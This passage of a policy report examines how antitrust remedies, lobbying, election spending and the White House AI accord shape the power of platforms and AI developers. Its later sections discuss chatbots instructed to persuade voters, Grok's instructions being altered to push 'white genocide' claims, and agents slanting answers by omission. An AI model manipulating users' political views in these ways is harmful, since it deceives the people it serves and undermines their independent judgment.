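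In September 2025 Judge Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or Gemini. Google must also share part of its search index and some data on how people use its results with qualified competitors, and sell them search results for a time. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying for default placement, but in December he limited default agreements to one year.

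Generative AI gave Mehta reasons both to broaden the remedies and to limit them. He extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini because Google could have used the same kind of contract to win the market for assistants. But he decided against heavier intervention partly because AI developers had already become serious, well-funded competitors. Those developers also stand to gain from the search data Google must share. OpenAI's Nick Turley testified in 2025 that ChatGPT was years away from answering 80 percent of queries with its own search technology, and that Google had turned down OpenAI's request to buy its results.

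Banning the payments might have helped Google more than its rivals. According to trial testimony, Apple received 36 percent of Google's advertising revenue from searches in the iPhone's browser. For every $100 these searches earned, Google paid Apple $36 and kept $64. If the court had banned the payments, Google would have kept everything it earned from people who still chose it, so it would have come out ahead unless its revenue from these searches fell by more than 36 percent. Apple would have lost its $36 either way. Mehta worried that a ban would harm companies like Apple and smaller ones such as Mozilla, whose Firefox browser depends on Google's money.

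Both sides have appealed in the Google search case. Antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google is otherwise "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). Google wants the court to overturn the verdict and the requirement to share data.

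The DC Circuit will hear arguments in the Google and Meta cases in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The data sharing in the Google search case is also behind schedule. At a hearing on October 30, Judge Mehta said he was concerned about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Google says the enforcers are asking for more than Mehta ordered (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

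In the EU, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act similarly requires Google to share anonymized data on searches and clicks with other search engines. The Commission decided in July 2026 that chatbots with a search function qualify for this data, and Google must start sharing in January 2027. It can charge for the extra cost of supplying the data, plus a reasonable return.

### Who gains

| Rule | What the platform loses | Who is best placed to gain |
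|---|---|---|
| Equal access to phone features (EU) | Apple's and Google's ability to reserve features for their own assistants | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, plus small developers that can pass certification |
| WhatsApp order (EU) | Meta AI's position as the only assistant there | Small assistants that depend on WhatsApp |
| Limits on default contracts (US) | Google's exclusivity, but not its right to pay | Apple, and AI developers rich enough to bid |
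| Sharing search data (EU and US) | Part of Google's advantage from its many users | Microsoft's Bing, and chatbots that search the web |

Several of the firms that gain from competition law are themselves platforms. Meta makes no phone, so access to Siri's features would be very useful for its agent, Muse. Apple complained in December 2024 that Meta had already made 15 requests under the Digital Markets Act for access to Apple's systems, more than any other company. Google can also use the act to request the same iPhone access for Gemini that Siri has, even though Siri runs on models that Apple built with Gemini's help. Apple could benefit from the American remedy. Google can still pay it, and because the contracts are no longer exclusive and last only a year, Apple can sell other placements to OpenAI or Anthropic and raise its price often.

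Small developers gain less than the Commission hopes. Certification is free, but developers must pay for the security work needed to prepare for it. If that work costs $2 million a year, it comes to less than a cent per user for an assistant with 500 million users, but $10 per user for a start-up with 200,000. OpenAI and Anthropic, which already lead the market for AI agents alongside Google, will also benefit from free access to Android, and they can pay a cost-based price for search data more easily than small developers can.

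In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said that half of the complainants in the WhatsApp case were American AI companies, and presented this as proof that the EU was not protecting its own firms. It also suggests that American AI companies expect to benefit. She hoped that many of Europe's roughly 6,700 AI start-ups would use the opening too. OpenAI would manage without WhatsApp, but a start-up has no other cheap way to reach people, so it could owe its existence to the rule even if it gained few users.

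A frontier developer that displaced the platforms could become a gatekeeper itself. The Digital Markets Act covers virtual assistants as well as operating systems. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. If the Commission put ChatGPT or Muse on its list, their owners would have many of the duties Apple has now.

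### Whether regulators can act in time

The usual criticism of competition law is that the market has changed by the time enforcement takes effect. Kirkwood cites a study that found the European Commission's investigations into illegal conduct last almost four years on average. Its case over Google's shopping service began in 2010 and ended in 2024. The Commission first fined Google over its Android practices in 2018, and the EU's top court confirmed a fine of €4.125 billion only on July 2, 2026, according to PPC Land.

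Delay can also cause a case to fail. In November 2025 a judge ruled against the US Federal Trade Commission, which had sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. He found that by then TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta. The agency's appeal will also be heard in January.

| Dispute | Start | First binding order | Effect for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, EU | Ban announced October 15, 2025 | June 9, 2026 | Five working days later |
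| Android, EU | Proceedings opened January 27, 2026 | July 16, 2026 | By August 1, 2027, and a year later for several assistants listening at once |
| Siri AI, EU | Apple's announcement in June 2026 | None | No date |
| Google search, US | Suit filed October 2020 | September 2025 | Data sharing not ready in October 2026 |

The WhatsApp case is the best evidence that regulators can keep up. The Commission used interim measures, which are temporary orders it can issue before deciding a case if it finds a likely breach and an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The order came 237 days after Meta announced the ban and 145 days after the ban took effect. That is very fast by the Commission's standards, though Luzia would have struggled to survive five months without its main channel. Italy issued its order before the ban took effect, which shows that regulators can avoid that gap.

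Interim measures have worked only under favorable conditions, however. Before the Meta case, the Commission had last used them in 2019. Ribera stressed that Meta did not have to build anything and only had to return to its earlier practice. Apple and Google have never given other assistants the access they give their own, so an interim order against them could not restore an earlier arrangement. Somebody would have to design a new one and check that it is safe. That would probably take at least about as long as the six months the Commission spent on Android, and Google then has another year to build it.

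Some of the features in the order may matter less by the time the Android deadline arrives, because AI may change a lot before then. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling about every four months, the pace METR has measured for recent models, AI will be able to complete tasks more than 20 times as long at the deadline as when the proceedings opened. Muse already shops without operating the apps on its user's phone. An agent that reaches people's email, calendar and shops directly from a data center would gain little from permission to tap on their screens, although it would still be easier to use if it could hear its name when the phone was locked.

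## How much political influence the platforms would keep

In the first half of 2025, the European Commission's most senior officials recorded 146 meetings with Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and AI came up in 58 of them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025). A year later, the Commission ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp and told Google which parts of Android to open. The companies' access did not prevent those orders, though nobody knows how strict they would have been without it.

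The platform firms' political influence, meaning their ability to get governments to act or hold back, has four main sources. The firms spend money on lobbying and campaigns, control much of what citizens see, supply services that governments depend on, and bring jobs and investment to particular places. Transformative AI would probably strengthen some of these and weaken others, and AI developers are building up the same sources of influence.

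### Lobbying and campaign money

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington between July and September 2026, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Apple spent $3.1 million, a company record (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also set records but spent less (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Microsoft's figure below comes from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, and Amazon's is an average for 2024.

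| Company | Federal lobbying per quarter | Campaign money |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | $65 million planned for its own groups in state races |
| Amazon | Nearly $5 million (2024) | A company committee that gives to both parties |
| Apple | $3.1 million | No company committee |
| Microsoft | About $2.5 million (first half of 2026) | A company committee that gives to both parties |
| Anthropic | $2.1 million | About $40 million to a group that favors stricter rules |
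| OpenAI | $1.5 million | $50 million from its president and his wife |

The campaign figures for Meta, Amazon and Microsoft come from the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Company PACs are small by comparison. Meta's gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, an average of less than $4,500 each, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc.: PAC contributions to Congress*. Meta planned to spend about 100 times that total, $65 million, on state races.

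The AI developers are quickly catching up in lobbying. Anthropic's highest quarterly lobbying spending in 2025 was only slightly above $1 million. It now spends about 12 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue, compared with about 9 cents for Meta. Both companies could already afford to lobby far more than they do, so if transformative AI made one of them ten times richer, its influence would not grow tenfold.

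AI might lower the value of a large lobbying budget. A campaign group with three employees could use AI agents to read every draft bill, write detailed comments and find the official responsible for each clause. But officials would still have limited time for meetings, so personal access would matter more, and established companies have plenty of it.

Despite its spending, the industry has also failed to win its main demand, that Congress block state AI laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that companies had resoundingly lost that fight, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026). Kak thought they had otherwise done well, because little else about regulation had changed.

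### The November 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national rules. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The main contest over federal AI policy was thus between people tied to two AI developers, while Meta put its money into the states.

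NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its money's effect, since it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 38 of its 48 candidates had a 97 percent chance of winning anyway and the other ten had even odds, about 42 would have won without its help. The group mostly lost the races where it took real risks. It and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

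Its best-known success came in a June primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost, but Public First had spent $15 million on his side, so money alone doesn't explain the result.

Both networks pulled back before November. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Brockman also withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

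Elon Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either network. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of that went to Texas, where Republicans lost nearly every statewide race. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants the new majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

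It is hard to tell how much of this was about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and in exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly, and in other polls, according to HR NEWS, AI ranked well below the issues that decide most votes. The Democrats would probably have done well anyway. Still, heavy spending did not protect the industry's allies in a bad year.

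Meta has the most to lose from the change of party. Dina Powell McCormick, who served in Trump's first administration, became its president in January 2026 and handles its relations with the White House. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* describes staff who now wonder whether this work leaned too far toward the Republicans. In late October, senior Democrats demanded that Meta explain why Instagram had temporarily shut down an anti-Trump account, and asked about the company's spending on Trump's projects. Meta has also given millions to Democratic nonprofits, so it can adjust, but Democrats will still be suspicious of it at the start of 2027.

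### Jobs and data centers

When Meta announced a data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in 2024, it promised to invest $10 billion and create about 500 permanent jobs, or $20 million per job. Few voters would owe their jobs to the site, but many could benefit from its taxes. The local school superintendent has said that some teachers received $50,000 bonuses because sales tax revenue had surged. Part of that revenue presumably comes from construction and will fall when construction ends.

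In most places, Amazon's influence comes from the jobs it provides. It has about 1.5 million workers, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and a governor who annoys the company risks losing some of those jobs in the state. If AI and robots did most of the work, Amazon would still have buildings and pay taxes there, but it would lose much of this influence. Meta's staff has already shrunk. The company reported 66,775 employees in September 2026, 15 percent fewer than a year earlier, while its revenue grew by 26 percent.

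Data centers would matter more in an economy that ran on AI, as factories did in an industrial one. That would favor Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which build many data centers, over Apple, which builds few. It would also help AI developers such as Anthropic, whose long-term contracts get data centers built.

But data centers have become a political burden in some places. In a Gallup poll in March, nearly half of Americans, and about 40 percent of Republicans, strongly opposed building one in their area. Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on the issue and defeated Republican incumbents. Powell McCormick said in November that every large data center company was asking whether it needed to build abroad. Threats to invest elsewhere often win concessions, but Trump responded to this one by warning that the government would penalize companies that built abroad.

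### Who wrote the White House Accord

The Trump administration has asked a small group of companies to help make the rules for advanced AI. In August 2026 it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss regulating frontier models, then kept the resulting framework private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A coalition of groups asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing laws (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

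The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on September 29, is public but has no legal force. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Under the one-page text, each company commits to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
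- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes problems.

The companies agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

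On December 3, the White House met the signatories and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and a board committee should have met to review its compliance.

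The six companies at the December meeting were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The same six signed the accord in September, when Musk signed for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. So Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were missing in December because they had never signed, not because the White House had dropped them. Their reasons for not signing would be more informative than their absence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the September lunch, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Apple did not attend, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

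Microsoft and Amazon may have stayed out because the accord was for frontier developers, though Nvidia signed and it mainly sells chips. The text also covers companies that deploy frontier models, as Microsoft does in Copilot and Amazon does on Bedrock. The two companies may instead have wanted to avoid making promises that Congress might turn into law. In either case, their absence doesn't show that they lack influence, since a company with good access to the White House can also stay out without much risk.

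The accord's origin is the strongest evidence that a platform firm can still shape the rules. Mark Zuckerberg got the idea from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. He discussed it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to the other companies before the lunch. Five people familiar with the meeting described him to Politico as the chief architect (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). But he was drafting modest, voluntary commitments that rivals could easily accept, and he might have had less say over binding ones.

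### Whether governments would deal mainly with the strongest developer

Some people expect AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to gain the most influence and to get officials' attention first. They argue that a model that finds security holes faster than any team of experts is valuable to a spy agency and dangerous in an enemy's hands. A government would want early access to it, a say in who else gets it and advice from people who understand it, and only the developer can offer all three. If AI also did most economic work, taxes, jobs and military strength would depend on the same few companies.

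There are already signs that the US government makes AI policy company by company, which favors companies with direct access to officials. In June 2026 it halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). OpenAI's lobbyists discussed security tests for its most advanced models with the White House and two government departments. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told the Financial Times that even written policy tends to take the form of letters to one company rather than rules for everyone.

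The Fable case also shows that government attention can be unwelcome. The US could stop Anthropic from selling its product, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from both Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, while Apple faces nothing similar over Siri. Owning the strongest system gives a company something to bargain with, but it is also the state's best reason to take control.

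One argument that the platforms would keep political influence is that a government can do little with a model alone. Suppose a health ministry wants the strongest model to check its software for security holes. The model has to run in a data center that the government trusts with sensitive files, which for most Western governments probably means one run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The ministry may keep its files and staff accounts in Microsoft's software, and its employees carry iPhones. It would use phones and social networks to warn the public of a leak. Each of these suppliers could refuse or delay service, and the ministry couldn't replace all of them quickly.

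In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. A supplier can disrupt a government's work by withdrawing service, but it gains lasting influence only if the alternatives are much worse.

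The same reasoning applies to models, so the disagreement depends largely on how far ahead the leading developer gets. While several models are about equally good, a government can change developers more easily than it can move its records out of Office. If one model were far better than the rest, the government would have three or four clouds to choose from but only one developer. That developer would still need a cloud to run its model, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google would keep some influence through their contracts with it. Apple and Meta have no large cloud for governments, so they would rely more on their influence over the public.

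### Influence over what citizens see

About 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps on an average day in September 2026. A company that chooses what so many people see can affect elections even without taking a side. On the day of the 2010 US congressional election, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Researchers estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes, roughly one for every 180 people who saw it.

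Meta has also used its reach to bargain. In February 2021 it removed news from Facebook in Australia for about a week in response to a bill that would have made it pay publishers. The government changed the bill, and Meta restored the news.

Governments can also put pressure on the company that controls the channel, and politicians have reason to do so when it reaches billions of people. In 2024 Trump threatened Zuckerberg with prison if he interfered in the election. After Trump won, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and agreed to pay $22 million toward his presidential library to settle a lawsuit over suspending his accounts. Zuckerberg gave other reasons for ending fact-checking, and he may have believed them.

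AI agents could take over part of this role. Someone who asks an agent for their news each morning sees what it selects and may never open Facebook. The feed would lose influence, as Amazon's sponsored listings do when an agent does the shopping.

### Who would shape an agent's answers

Suppose a resident of a Louisiana town asks an AI agent whether to support a new data center there. The answer depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which affects, for example, how readily it gives political opinions. It also depends on whoever wrote the standing instructions the model reads before every conversation, whoever chose where it looks for news, and whoever stores what it remembers about the resident, perhaps that she works in construction.

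| Decision | Siri AI | Meta's Muse | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model was trained | Apple, partly using Google's Gemini | Meta | The developer the user picks |
| Standing instructions | Apple | Meta | Mostly the user |
| Where it looks for news | Apple | Meta | The user |
| Where it keeps the user's history | On the user's phone | With Meta | On the user's computer |

Meta makes almost every choice that could slant Muse's answers, and it has its own large data center in Louisiana. Apple controls most of these choices without training a model from scratch. OpenClaw gives users the most control, but few people would set it up.

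Changing an agent's standing instructions is probably the quickest way to change what it tells people. In May 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, corrected it within about a day and began publishing the instructions. Changing a model's behavior through training takes much longer, and the effects are harder to predict.

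Experiments provide evidence that such instructions can change minds. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk with chatbots instructed to argue for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, likely Trump voters who talked with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved nearly 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. The participants had knowingly agreed to discuss politics with an AI, and a shift on the scale does not necessarily mean a changed vote. However, an agent that people consult every day would have many more chances to persuade them.

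Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that instructions and fine-tuning increased persuasiveness more than model size did. If a mid-sized model with good instructions persuades nearly as well as the strongest one, Apple or Meta would need only the agent that people use by default, not the best model, to influence the public. The most persuasive models in the study were also less accurate.

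A developer can limit what platforms do with its models, as Microsoft does for its own models in its draft code of conduct. If a platform told the model to praise one party, a rule against political manipulation could make the model refuse. The platform could then look for a developer with looser rules, or run an open-weight model that nobody else can restrict. Developers would strongly influence public debate only if one or two of them supplied nearly all agents. In that case, a slant in one model's training would reach people through many phones and apps at once, and the platforms might not notice.

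Outsiders could detect some kinds of slant more easily in an AI agent than in a news feed. Researchers can ask an agent the same question a thousand times, swap the names of the political parties and compare the answers, whereas only Meta can see what its feed shows all its users. This test works less well when answers depend on personal context, because a construction worker and a neighbor who worries about electricity bills may get different answers for good reasons. An agent could also be slanted by omission, for example by never mentioning electricity bills to the construction worker.

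Users can influence what they hear by asking for the opposing case, naming the newspapers they trust or changing agents. Many will do none of this, and a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to let its agent tell them what they already believe. If users could move their history to another agent, a platform that slanted its answers would risk losing them. This would limit the influence of both developers and platforms, and politicians would gain less by pressuring a single company to change what the public hears.
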